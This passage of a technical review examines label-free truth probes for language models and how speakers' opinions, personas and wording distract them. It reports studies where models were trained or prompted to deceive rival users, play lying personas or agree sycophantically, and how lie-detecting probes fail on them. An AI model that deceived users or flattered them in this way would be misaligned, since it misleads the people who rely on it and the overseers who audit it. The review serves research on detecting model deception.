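With random words, clustering raised the accuracy of both label-free probes from near chance to about 80 percent, although the labelled probe was still more accurate. Clustering also usually helped on five other models and at several layers. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, the labelled probe was 85 percent accurate on held-out reviews, which shows that the opinion had not removed the sentiment from the activations.

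The opinion results are harder to explain. Clustering raised CCS accuracy by 21 points but barely changed the PCA probe's, although both used the same normalized activations. Laurito and colleagues attribute the CCS gain to removing Alice's opinion, but they also report that her opinion influenced only a few of the CCS probes on Mistral-7B. The rest had low accuracy on sentiment even though her opinion didn't influence them, so their errors must have had another cause, which clustering may also have removed. The PCA probe was already 68 percent accurate before clustering, so her opinion cannot have been its only problem either. Over all six models, clustering helped less with opinions than with random words, and for Phi-2 it made the probes worse.

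The method also has a weakness that random opinions do not reveal. The more reliable the speaker is, the more truth the normalization removes along with the opinion. Suppose Alice is right about 80 percent of the reviews. Then 80 percent of the reviews in the cluster where she says "positive" are positive. If truth contributes 1 for these reviews and −1 for the others, its mean in the cluster is 0.6, and subtracting the mean leaves 0.4 and −1.6. The variance of truth drops from 1 to 0.64. If Alice were always right, it would drop to zero.

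Something similar could happen without any speaker. Both halves of a pair contain the same review, so averaging them removes the truth of the completed answer but keeps the review's sentiment. If the algorithm separated positive reviews from negative ones, subtracting each cluster's mean would remove truth. The same should happen in a dataset that contains only positive reviews. The accuracy of about 80 percent in the random-word test suggests that the clusters did not form this way there. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the averages contain no information about the answer, and they say this needs more study.

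### A professor's answer

Canavan and colleagues tested a more natural kind of opinion in 2026, using the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B model without fine-tuning. Each prompt gave a school mathematics problem from the GSM8K dataset and two solutions, one right and one wrong, followed by the claim that the first was more correct than the second. One half of each contrast pair labeled this claim true, and the other labeled it false. To add an opinion, the researchers inserted a line in which the writer is unsure but reports that a professor gave a particular number as the answer. The number matched one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

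This prompt avoids two problems with the Alice prompt. It includes no statement that everyone copies the professor, and the professor's number can't match the last word, which is always "True" or "False". The model could still match the professor's number to the one in the first solution, but a probe would then need a feature that combines this match with the last word. An effect with this prompt is therefore better evidence that an opinion can distract a probe even when it doesn't simply repeat the answer.

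The professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Canavan and colleagues also tested distractors that involve no opinion by changing the style of one randomly chosen solution. Adding exclamation points, question marks and full stops changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and switching to the past or future tense changed it by less than 2. The methods tested include prompting methods as well as probes.

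A probe that always matched the professor's opinion would be right about half the time. One that started at 80 percent accuracy and lost 12 points would still be right on 68 percent of the problems, so a fall of this size doesn't mean that a probe now just predicts the professor's opinion. The result is therefore milder than the one for Chinchilla, where the probes' answers had little to do with the review.

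Canavan and colleagues suggest that the opinion did more damage than punctuation or tense because it is more salient to the model. This is plausible, but so far the main evidence that it is more salient is the damage itself. An independent test would measure how much of the variance in the activation differences each distractor explains.

Cluster normalization did not appreciably improve CCS or the PCA probe on these problems, possibly because the professor gives a different number each time. The sentence "Alice thinks it is positive" appears unchanged in half of the prompts, so those prompts can easily form a cluster. The professor's number and the two solutions change with each problem, so the prompts may not cluster by which solution the number matches. If this explanation is right, the method works best on distractors with fixed wording, which an experimenter could also find by reading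 the prompts.

Combining many probes gave only partial protection, even when Canavan and colleagues gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy labelled task of comparing two numbers. Rescaling the probes so that each had the same influence made the results with the professor worse. This is a little surprising, because one might expect an ensemble to work by diluting the few directions with the greatest variance.

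### Opinions that belong to the question

The experimenter chooses what Alice or the professor thinks, but some questions already contain an opinion. On the political statements in LIAR, every method except the ensembles of PCA directions followed political leaning even when Canavan and colleagues asked about factual correctness. When they asked whether each statement was left-wing, every method's answers agreed better with political leaning than with factual correctness, as they should. Most methods therefore followed political leaning whichever question was in the prompt.

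Experiments on comments from news sites gave a similar result. Even when the prompt asked only about sexual explicitness, almost every method's labels matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their sexual explicitness, or better. The exception was a prompting method that repeatedly feeds the model's own labels back to it as examples. A comment's toxicity, like political leaning, is the same in every template, so requiring labels to agree across templates cannot stop a method from labelling by toxicity.

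Farquhar, Varma and colleagues had earlier tried to show that CCS finds the beliefs of a political group. In a post about their paper, they report that they wrote statements implying a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, but the resulting probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. They list several possible reasons, including a bug and a model too weak to detect the pattern, and most of them still put the probability that their hypothesis is correct at 90 to 95 percent. The LIAR experiment only partly tests that hypothesis. It shows that probes can find political leaning instead of factual correctness, but a statement's leaning is not quite the same as whether a political group believes it.

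Farquhar and colleagues also point out that an experimenter may not notice a subtle distractor, such as some questions beginning with "What" and others with "Why". Rewording the questions could remove this pattern by accident, but an experimenter who does not know about it cannot check whether the new wordings vary it.

### Opposing opinions on the same question

Each question in the Alice and professor experiments contains only one opinion, so nothing in the training discourages a probe from tracking that opinion. Counterbalancing would change this by pairing each review with both of Alice's possible opinions, but no published study seems to have done so with a label-free truth probe. Based on the earlier variance calculation, averaging the activations of the two versions should cancel the effect of Alice's opinion, but pooling them should not. An experiment with only twice as many texts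 as the original could compare probes trained on one opinion per review, on both opinions pooled, and on both averaged. It could then measure how well each probe predicts the review's sentiment and Alice's opinion on new reviews that contain one opinion each.

The closest label-free study, *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), varies the context of a statement without mentioning any speaker. It places relevant premises, unrelated premises or premises made of random characters before statements based on school science questions. It tests contrast-consistent reflection, a variant of CCS that looks for a direction in which the two halves of a pair are mirror images.

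An unrelated premise should not change a probe's score for a statement. But when Schouten and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-2-7b using statements without premises, unrelated premises changed the score about 1.2 times as much as relevant ones did. This ratio fell to about 0.7 when they trained the probe on statements with relevant premises. However, the effect of a relevant premise also grew, from about 0.06 to 0.36 for statements that the premise supports, so the ratio could have fallen even if unrelated premises changed the score as much as before, or more. Both probes were trained with each statement in only one context, so the study did not test whether varying an irrelevant context during training makes a probe insensitive to it.

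Studies of sycophancy do use opposing opinions, but for other purposes. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) has a user state one position on a topic and, separately, the contradictory position. A model that agrees with both is sycophantic, while one that agrees with only one may hold that view. Models agreed with 93 percent of the opinions in the sycophantic group and with 96 percent of correct statements of hard fact, but altering the models' activations affected the two kinds of agreement differently. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, the user pushes the model to accept a true version and a false version of each fact, in ten formats. This is close to a counterbalanced training set, but the probes learn from labels.

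The clearest evidence that changing the speaker can separate truth from a competing feature also comes from labelled probes. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game in which the prompt contains a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on allies can learn either the true value or the prescribed answer, because the two always match for allies and differ only for rivals.

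In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with reinforcement learning to play the game, a probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value when tested on rivals, ranking nearly all the cases in the wrong order, as a probe for the prescribed answer would. A probe trained on both allies and rivals reached 1.000. The contrast was almost as large in two models that were only instructed to deceive rivals, so it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning.

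Two features of the experiment limit the comparison. The probe trained on both kinds of user had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers. The secret value also appears in the prompt, so the probe may detect a stored copy of it instead of a judgment about what is true.

This result also requires labels. Labeling the true value 1 trains the probe to group an ally case with a rival case that has the same secret, even though the prescribed answers differ. Pooling allies and rivals would not give CCS this signal. The prescribed answer is still a consistent yes/no property of each prompt, so by Theorem 1 a probe that tracks it can reach as low a loss as one that tracks the truth. A label-free method would have to link the two versions of each secret explicitly, by averaging them or by penalizing a probe that scores them differently.

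A study of a different kind of probe suggests that training on more speakers can help even without more data. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict which tasks a model prefers while it plays a particular character. With the total held at 2,000 training tasks, the average correlation between the probes' predictions and a new character's preferences rose from 0.49 with one character in the training data to 0.71 with four. Unlike the answer to a factual question, preferences are supposed to differ between characters, so the size of the gain may be different for truth probes.

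*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that labelled probes trained only on sycophantic lies by Llama-3.3-70B failed on other kinds of true and false statements. Training on all kinds together gave a single direction that worked well across them. Agreement across speakers is useful only if such a direction exists, since otherwise averaging over speakers would weaken the truth signal too. These probes were trained with labels for which statements were true in every setting, whereas a label-free probe would have to find the same direction from the agreement alone.

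## Models fine-tuned to answer differently for different speakers

A prompt can describe how a speaker answers, but the model may not follow the description. Phi-3 hardly reacted to Alice's opinions of films, and Llama-3-8B followed the anti-capitalist Alice's rule only roughly. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, gives the experimenter more control. The experimenter trains the model to answer correctly for one named speaker and to make particular mistakes for another. The experimenter then knows the true answer to every question and the answer each speaker would give, and can check whether a probe follows the true answer or the speaker's.

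### The quirky models and the test from Alice to Bob

Mallen and Belrose (2023, revised 2024) created "quirky" models by fine-tuning language models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors if and only if the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. When the prompt names Alice, the models answer correctly. For example, if Bob's rule were to add one to the first digit of every sum, a model would complete 34 + 25 with 59 for Alice and 69 for Bob.

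The prompts used several templates, 13 in the first version of the work. Varying the template makes it harder for a probe to rely on one wording, but only changing the speaker separates truth from Bob's answer, because Bob makes the same mistake about a given sum in all 13 templates.

The main test trains a probe on Alice's easy questions and applies it to Bob's hard ones. The easy questions represent cases where people can check the answers, and the hard ones represent cases where they can't and the model's output is also wrong. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which repeats the experiments on recurrent networks, describes the difficulty as finding patterns that generalize to questions whose answers nobody can verify.

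Mallen and Belrose measured how much of the gap between the two speakers a probe recovers. Suppose the model's answers have an AUROC of 0.95 with Alice and 0.35 with Bob. A probe that reproduces the model's answers would score 0.35 on Bob's questions and recover none of the gap, while one that scores 0.95 would recover all of it. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89 percent of the gap, which would be an AUROC of 0.88 in this example. On questions harder than those in its training set, it recovered 75 percent, which would be an AUROC of 0.80.

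The best probe mostly followed the truth rather than the speaker, but it was trained with labels, and CCS and the PCA probe did not match it. Probes were most independent of the model's output in the middle layers. This seems natural, since the last layers have to produce the model's answer, which is wrong for Bob.

A detector that looks for anomalies in the model's internal processing flagged untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95, so the activations also contained information that a probe could use to distinguish Bob's answers from Alice's. EleutherAI later scored VINC-S on the same benchmark.

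The experimenter has to use Alice's questions to decide which side of a label-free probe means "true". A probe that perfectly predicts Bob's answers might have an AUROC of 0.1 for the truth on his questions. Reversing the probe based on those questions would raise its AUROC to 0.9 and make it look truthful.

### What training on one speaker leaves open

Alice's questions alone can't teach even a labelled probe to prefer truth to the speaker's answer, because for Alice these are the same. The earlier model of the difference between the two halves of a contrast pair shows what the transfer test measures instead. Give truth strength 1 along the direction $u$ and the speaker's answer strength $s$ along an orthogonal direction $v$:

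$$D = \tau\, u + s\, a\, v,$$

where $\tau$ is again the sign of the correct answer and $a$ is the sign of the speaker's answer. For Alice, $a = \tau$, so every difference lies along $u + s v$, and the PCA probe learns that direction. On a question that Bob gets wrong, $a = -\tau$, and the probe's score is

$$\frac{(u + s v)\cdot(\tau u - s\tau v)}{\sqrt{1 + s^2}} = \tau\,\frac{1 - s^2}{\sqrt{1 + s^2}}.$$

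This score has the right sign only if $s$ is below 1. At $s = 0.5$ it is $0.67\,\tau$, which has the right sign but is smaller than the $1.12\,\tau$ on Alice's questions. At $s = 3$ it is $-2.53\,\tau$, and the probe gets all of these questions wrong. Success in the transfer test is therefore evidence that truth was the stronger of the two features in that model and layer, not that the training data made the probe insensitive to speakers.

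The strengths evidently differ between models. The result for the quirky models suggests that truth was usually stronger, at least in the middle layers. In Jayabahu's game, the probe trained only on allies failed on rivals, as expected if $s$ is large.

Suppose instead that the training data includes both speakers, with each question appearing once with Alice and once with Bob, and that Bob is always wrong. Because this design is counterbalanced, averaging the activation differences of the two versions cancels the speaker's answer, however large $s$ is. A PCA probe trained on the pooled pairs still finds truth only when $s$ is below 1.

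That is the best case for averaging. When Bob is wrong about only half of the questions, averaging cancels the speaker's answer only on that half, because the two speakers agree on the rest. The PCA probe trained on the averages then classifies Bob's errors correctly only if $s$ is below about 1.22, compared with 1 for pooling. Averaging only the questions on which Alice and Bob disagree could do better. Those questions are known in a quirky model, and in a model with unknown speakers, comparing its answers for different speakers might identify them without labels.

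### Persona coordinates

Researchers can also use many speakers for the opposite purpose, to find the direction along which speakers differ. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), Mahadik and Skapars prompted Llama 3.2-3B to play 16 characters. Eight were deceptive, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, seven were honest, such as a whistleblower and a fact checker, and one was the default assistant. Every character answered the same ten questions under two versions of its instructions.

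Mahadik and Skapars averaged the activations over all of a character's responses to get one vector per character, subtracted the mean of the 16 vectors, and applied PCA. The first principal component cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, with the default assistant near the honest group. They then scored responses for deception by their position along this component, in five datasets not used in the PCA. They did the same for sycophancy with 11 other characters and five other datasets. The first component transferred to new data in both cases. It and the difference between the harmful and harmless averages were among the most consistent directions tested.

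PCA receives no labels here, so this classifier is unsupervised in the same sense as the PCA probe for truth. But Mahadik and Skapars chose the characters for being deceptive or honest, in nearly equal numbers, and gave them questions about omitting information. Choosing the characters this way is a form of labeling, because it makes deception the most obvious difference between the 16 vectors. If the characters had differed mainly in age or profession, the first component would presumably be something else.

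Persona coordinates average over questions to isolate what depends on the speaker, the reverse of a truth probe's averaging over speakers to isolate what depends on the question. The resulting axis may be the kind of distractor that a truth probe should ignore, so an experimenter might try removing it from the activations before training CCS. Removing it could hurt the probe, however, because a direction that separates liars from honest characters may contain some of the truth direction.

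Persona coordinates also helped labelled probes. Mahadik and Skapars trained probes on only the first three components instead of the full activations. Transfer improved for most pairs of datasets, although accuracy sometimes fell when training and test data came from the same dataset. Adding characters did not steadily improve the results, which fits the earlier point that the number of speakers matters less than how they differ. For sycophancy, the datasets formed two clusters, and probes trained on one cluster did poorly on the other. The main results come from one small model, with supporting results from Llama 3-8B.

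### Truth directions after persona training

If fine-tuning a model to play a character rotated its truth direction, a probe's success across fine-tuned speakers would be little evidence that it works for ordinary ones, and averaging over fine-tuned speakers would weaken the truth signal. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested for this rotation. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B for each of 30 characters, from Charles Darwin to Gandalf, on 300 questions answered in character. They then measured the truth direction with supervised probes trained on 800 true and 800 false statements.

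A new truth probe trained on each copy pointed in nearly the same direction as the original model's probe (cosine about 0.97), so the fine-tuning left the truth direction almost unchanged. The fine-tuned models still played their characters convincingly, giving in-character answers about their identity 98 percent of the time across the 15 historical characters.

A more informative comparison is between claims, all false today, that a historical character would have believed and those the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves, but would have rejected other false claims about similar topics. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning raised the average score of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. These beliefs must have scored about 0.38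 before fine-tuning, perhaps because a once-respectable theory sounds more plausible than an ordinary falsehood.

Open Character Training, a deeper method, had a larger effect, raising the same false beliefs by 0.12. It first trains a model to prefer responses that fit a written description of the character's voice and worldview, then fine-tunes it on introspective descriptions written in character. When Sturgeon and colleagues challenged each model after it had asserted such a belief, models trained this way maintained the belief 62 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

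This training also rotated the truth direction. For the 15 historical characters, its average cosine with the original direction was 0.40, compared with 0.82 after ordinary fine-tuning. If the truth directions for different speakers within one model had a cosine of 0.40 with each other, then by the earlier formula an experimenter would need 22 speakers instead of 10 to overcome a redrawn distractor of strength 3. With a cosine of 0.82, the experimenter would need 11. These numbers are only rough guides, because Sturgeon and colleagues compared each trained copy with the original model, not the speakers with one another.

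They also looked for a direction that represents what a character would endorse. A labelled probe separated the era's false beliefs from other falsehoods with 95 percent accuracy, and its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction. An endorsement feature can therefore exist alongside a truth feature without overlapping it. But every statement in this comparison was false, so the probe could not use truth to separate them, which makes a cosine near zero less surprising. The probe may also have learned to distinguish real superseded theories from invented errors, regardless of who is speaking. Even if the two features are orthogonal, CCS could still find endorsement instead of truth, because a label-free probe picks whichever feature is stronger.

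### Are fine-tuned speakers like the ones a model already knows?

Bob is an artificial speaker whose rule depends on a single keyword and is learned in a short period of fine-tuning. By contrast, a model learns what physicians, conspiracy theorists and Darwin tend to believe during pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text. With Bob, the model might still compute the correct answer and alter it only in its late layers. Truth would then stay prominent in the middle layers, and the transfer test would be easier than for speakers whose beliefs affect the model's processing from the start.

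The persona study gives a partial answer, because Sturgeon and colleagues induced the same characters by prompting and by fine-tuning. Both methods lowered the truth scores of false statements, but less so for statements the character would believe. The difference, in the probe's units, was 0.86 for prompting and 0.93 for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models also received the character prompt, so ordinary fine-tuning added very little to the prompt's effect. This weakens the objection to fine-tuning itself, but leaves open whether Bob resembles Darwin, whom the model knew beforehand. The results for Open Character Training also show that the depth of the training matters.

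Speakers that come only from pretraining can be harder for probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to play 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, who deny well-known facts. They collected each character's false answers and the default assistant's true answers to the same questions. Because the prompt alone identifies which of these answers are true, they also placed both answers after the same character prompt, so that only the answer differed.

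The table shows the AUROC of five labelled or instruction-based probes on Llama 3.3 70B. In the persona-belief test, a character privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, but is not instructed to say it. In the compliance test, the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction and the correct answer breaks it.

| Training data of the probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Persona belief | Compliance |
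|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful, using PCA | 0.921 | 0.824 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

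Two of the probes fell below chance once the prompts were the same. The compliance column suggests that they had learned compliance along with truth, because in most earlier training sets the true answer is also the one that follows the instructions. Under a flat-earther's prompt, the answer that follows the instructions is false. Both probes did fairly well or very well on the persona-belief test, so they were not simply following the character's beliefs.

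These failures don't show that prompted speakers are inherently harder for probes than fine-tuned ones. Mallen and Belrose trained and tested on the same datasets, changing only the speaker and the difficulty, while most probes in the table were trained on material quite different from the test data. A cleaner test would be to teach one model Bob's rule by fine-tuning and another through examples in the prompt, then run the Alice-to-Bob test on both.

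The last row shows the effect of training on conflicting contexts with labels that connect them. Von Klinski and colleagues used the training formats of the row above and added a third topic, as well as questions for which the prompt orders a wrong answer. The labels for these questions were based on truth rather than obedience to the prompt. CCS uses no labels, so pooling the same material would not show it which of the two to track, as with Jayabahu's allies and rivals.

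Even with labels, a probe can pass such tests and fail another. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" had a nearly perfect AUROC on the persona-belief and compliance tests, and on a third test, where the false answer was more likely. Its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers were given under the same character prompt.

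## A training penalty for disagreement between paraphrases

A truth probe should give roughly the same credence to any two statements with the same meaning, as a logically consistent person would. Averaging activations over several wordings weakens features that vary between them, but it does not explicitly reward the probe for scoring the wordings alike. In spring 2023, EleutherAI began a project that added this reward to the training objective, and later published it as VINC-S (variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision). The group judged the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful".

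### The four terms

In VINC-S, a cluster is a set of statements with nearly identical meanings, such as one review and its answer written in four templates. (The clusters in cluster normalization group different questions instead.) Each contrast pair has a cluster for each half, and the mean activation of a cluster is its centroid:

$$\bar\phi_i^+ = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\phi(x_{i,t}^+), \qquad \bar\phi_i^- = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\phi(x_{i,t}^-).$$

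Take a direction $w$ of length 1, and let $a_i = w^\top\bar\phi_i^+$ and $b_i = w^\top\bar\phi_i^-$ be the positions of the two centroids along it. VINC-S rates the direction by

$$J(w) = \alpha J_{\text{var}} + \gamma J_{\text{neg}} + \beta J_{\text{inv}} + \delta J_{\text{sup}},$$

where the weights are zero or positive and the terms are

$$J_{\text{var}} = \operatorname{Var}(a) + \operatorname{Var}(b), \qquad J_{\text{neg}} = -2\operatorname{Cov}(a, b),$$

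$$J_{\text{inv}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}_t\!\left(w^\top\phi(x_{i,t}^+)\right) + \operatorname{Var}_t\!\left(w^\top\phi(x_{i,t}^-)\right)\right].$$

The variance term is larger for directions along which questions differ more. The negation-consistency term is positive when the two halves of a pair tend to lie on opposite sides. The invariance term subtracts the variance between paraphrases of the same statement, so it is at most zero. The optional supervision term, $J_{\text{sup}}$, requires labels and grows with the distance between the average true statement and the average false one.

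If $\alpha = \gamma = 1$ and the other weights are zero, $J$ equals $\operatorname{Var}(a - b)$, which the PCA probe maximizes when the experimenter first averages activations over paraphrases. VINC-S therefore averages over paraphrases even when the invariance weight $\beta$ is zero.

The invariance term is not enough on its own, because a direction along which nothing varies also has no disagreement between paraphrases. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem in models that answer questions about medical images. It combines a penalty for giving different answers to paraphrases of a question with a term that rewards correct answers. A label-free probe has no correct answers to use, so the variance term has to rule out directions along which nothing varies.

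### Erasing which paraphrase the model read

Suppose two templates shift activations by 5 and −5 along the truth direction. The invariance term would penalize this gap as disagreement and push the probe away from the truth direction. EleutherAI therefore erases linear information about which paraphrase and which half of the pair an activation comes from before fitting the probe.

It uses a method called least-squares concept erasure, which *LEACE* (2023) introduced. The method changes the activations as little as possible, in mean squared distance, while preventing any linear classifier from predicting the erased property better than a constant guess would. This requires every group to have the same mean. A variant called oracle LEACE uses the known group label $z$ of each activation $x$:

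$$x' = x - \Sigma_{xz}\Sigma_{zz}^{+}\left(z - E[z]\right),$$

where $\Sigma_{xz}$ is the covariance between activations and labels, and $\Sigma_{zz}^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the labels' own covariance. This is what remains after a linear regression of $x$ on $z$, plus a constant. If $z$ records each combination of template and half, the regression predicts the group's mean. The formula then subtracts that mean, just as per-template normalization does, and adds back the overall mean.

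Ordinary LEACE does not need a new text's group label, because it removes whole directions from every activation. For a property with two values, it removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains. If that direction overlaps with truth, LEACE also removes some of the truth signal.

Groups can have equal means and still be distinguishable. Suppose a probe gives three texts in one template the scores −1, −1 and 2, and three texts in another template 0, 0 and 0. Both means are zero, but a text from the second template outscores one from the first in two thirds of pairings. An opinion that varies from review to review can likewise average to zero within each template and remain after the erasure. The invariance term is meant to penalize the use of such features.

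### One matrix and its leading eigenvector

Each term of $J$ is a quadratic function of $w$, so the whole objective has the form $w^\top A w$, where $A$ is a weighted sum of four matrices computed from the activations. To maximize it over directions of length 1, one sets the derivative of

$$w^\top A w - \lambda\left(w^\top w - 1\right)$$

to zero, which gives $Aw = \lambda w$. Only the eigenvectors of $A$ satisfy this equation. Multiplying both sides by $w^\top$ shows that $J(w) = \lambda$, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

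Unlike CCS, this procedure doesn't start from random weights, so the same data always give the same direction. The direction's sign is still arbitrary, and EleutherAI uses labelled examples to decide which end means "true".

"Largest" here means most positive. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, but the invariance term can make some eigenvalues of $A$ negative. An algorithm that selects the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value could therefore choose the direction that the penalty was supposed to exclude.

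### The penalty in the earlier example

We can apply a simplified penalty to the earlier numerical example, in which truth had strength 1 and the distractor had strength 3. We set $\alpha = \gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, and penalize the variance of the differences between the halves instead of the variance of each half. With four templates, a redrawn opinion has a variance of 2.25 after averaging. Its variance between versions of the same question averages 9, using the sample variance that divides by $k - 1$, so its score is $2.25 - 9\beta$.

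| Feature | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opinion redrawn for each version | 2.25 | 1.35 | 0.45 | −2.25 |
| Opinion fixed for each question | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Truth scores higher than the redrawn opinion once $\beta$ exceeds $1.25/9$, or about 0.14. With averaging alone, this took ten templates. At $\beta = 0.5$, the redrawn opinion has the larger eigenvalue in absolute value, so an algorithm that ignored the sign would select it. The fixed opinion keeps its score of 9 at any $\beta$ because it never varies between versions of a question.

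The full VINC-S penalty measures the variance in each half separately. If the opinion adds 1.5 to one half and subtracts 1.5 from the other, the two variances add up to 4.5 instead of 9. The probe then recovers truth rather than the opinion only when $\beta$ is above about 0.28.

A penalty can also help when truth changes direction between templates, where averaging works poorly. Suppose the truth directions in the four templates are orthogonal. The best single direction for truth then lies midway between them and has a variance of 0.25. Truth has the same strength along it in every template, so the simplified penalty does not reduce its score. Truth scores higher than the redrawn opinion for any $\beta$ above 0.22, although no number of templates would have been enough with averaging alone.

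But a large penalty weight $\beta$ can give truth a low score if some wordings weaken it. If truth has strength 1 in two templates and 0.2 in the other two, its score is about $0.36 - 0.21\beta$. When $\beta$ is above about 1.7, this score is negative, which is worse than the score of a direction along which nothing varies. An experimenter without labels would have no obvious way to choose a weight in the useful range.

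### Results on the quirky models

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the 12 quirky-model tasks, training probes on Alice's easy questions and testing them on Bob's harder ones. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Computing it doesn't require a cutoff between "true" and "false". If the true statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and the false ones 0.5 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give about 0.5.

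The group tried VINC-S with and without the variance term, varying the relative weights of the other three terms in both cases. It also generated the paraphrases in two ways, one of which put a standard frame around every paraphrase. The table gives the average AUROC over all layers with these standardized templates.

| Probe | Transfer AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | 0.648 |
| Difference in means (supervision term only) | 0.630 |
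| PCA baseline (variance and negation consistency, equally weighted) | 0.611 |

All the effects were small, and EleutherAI concludes only that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful". On average, the best settings correctly ranked about two more true-false pairs per hundred than the difference in means did. A gain of 22 pairs per hundred on one of the 12 tasks, with no change on the others, would produce this difference.

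The lead over the PCA baseline is larger, but it is weak evidence that the invariance term helps. EleutherAI reports that the best settings were all those that included variance and left out negation consistency, so the invariance weight apparently made no difference among them. The lead may come entirely from dropping the negation-consistency term, which was harmful when the group averaged over all layers.

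That result is surprising because the point of contrast pairs is that truth flips with the answer. Without the negation term, the objective does not favour features that flip, because the variance term can be equally large whether the two halves of a pair lie on the same side of zero or on opposite sides. Subtracting the two halves' scores at test time cancels whatever they share, which may have reduced the effect of removing the negation term. The variance term, by contrast, proved important, although the group had suspected it was useless because it had no principled justification.

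The averages over all layers include many layers that nobody would choose for a probe. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained with labels on simple statements about cities ranked negated versions of the statements almost exactly backwards, a problem that disappeared in the middle layers. EleutherAI also reported results for the earliest informative layer, the first one where the AUROC on Alice's questions gets 95 percent of the way from 0.5 to its maximum. If the maximum is 0.90, this is the first layer to reach 0.88. At that layer, nearly every combination of weights that included variance did well, so the comparison could hardly distinguish between them.

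The invariance term also had little to penalize in this benchmark. The probes were trained only on prompts with Alice, whose answer to a question is the same in every paraphrase. A probe that follows the speaker's answer therefore incurs no penalty, and neither does one that follows an opinion fixed for each question. If each cluster had contained both Alice and Bob, the term could have discouraged probes from following the speaker's answer.

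For every probe in the comparison, EleutherAI already guarded against differences in wording by training on centroids and averaging scores over paraphrases at test time. Scoring one paraphrase at a time would show more clearly whether the penalty made the probe itself less sensitive to wording.

EleutherAI notes another limitation. Its probes read the activations at the answer, whereas fine-tuning trained the models to predict the answer from the end of the prompt. Fine-tuning may therefore have had less predictable effects on the activations that the probes read.

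### A consistency loss in weak-to-strong training

EleutherAI cites one earlier negative result as some evidence that paraphrase invariance may not help in general. The result is from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a strong model can learn from a weaker one's imperfect labels. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels. The larger model was usually more accurate than the small one, but less accurate than if it had been trained on correct labels.

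To try to narrow this gap, they had the larger model rephrase each input and added a loss that penalized disagreement between its predictions for the original and the rephrased version. This did not improve results on a selected subset of language datasets. The experiment was preliminary, and they note that they did not tune their methods optimally.

It is also fairly weak evidence about truth probes. The method trained the whole model instead of a probe, and it used labels, even if some were wrong. A larger model can satisfy the consistency loss by copying its supervisor's mistake in both wordings of a question, so the loss doesn't push it to correct the mistake. There may also have been little copying to prevent, since larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did.

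A different additional loss, which rewarded the larger model for confident predictions even when they contradicted the weak labels, worked much better. It raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25 to nearly 80 percent for the smallest supervisor and largest student. As with the variance term in VINC-S, rewarding a strong signal helped more than requiring agreement between wordings.

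EleutherAI later ran its own weak-to-strong experiments, in which the half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 supervised Llama 3 8B. The group changed the loss and used probes to correct or filter the weak labels, with mostly negative results. It did not try adding a paraphrase term to the loss, and it warns that its findings may not carry over to larger models.

### Whether stronger models agree more across paraphrases

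EleutherAI still considers paraphrase invariance worth revisiting because its rationale is more likely to hold in more capable models. Presumably, such models are closer to a logically consistent person, who judges a statement by its meaning. Their representation of truth would then vary less between wordings and incur a smaller penalty.

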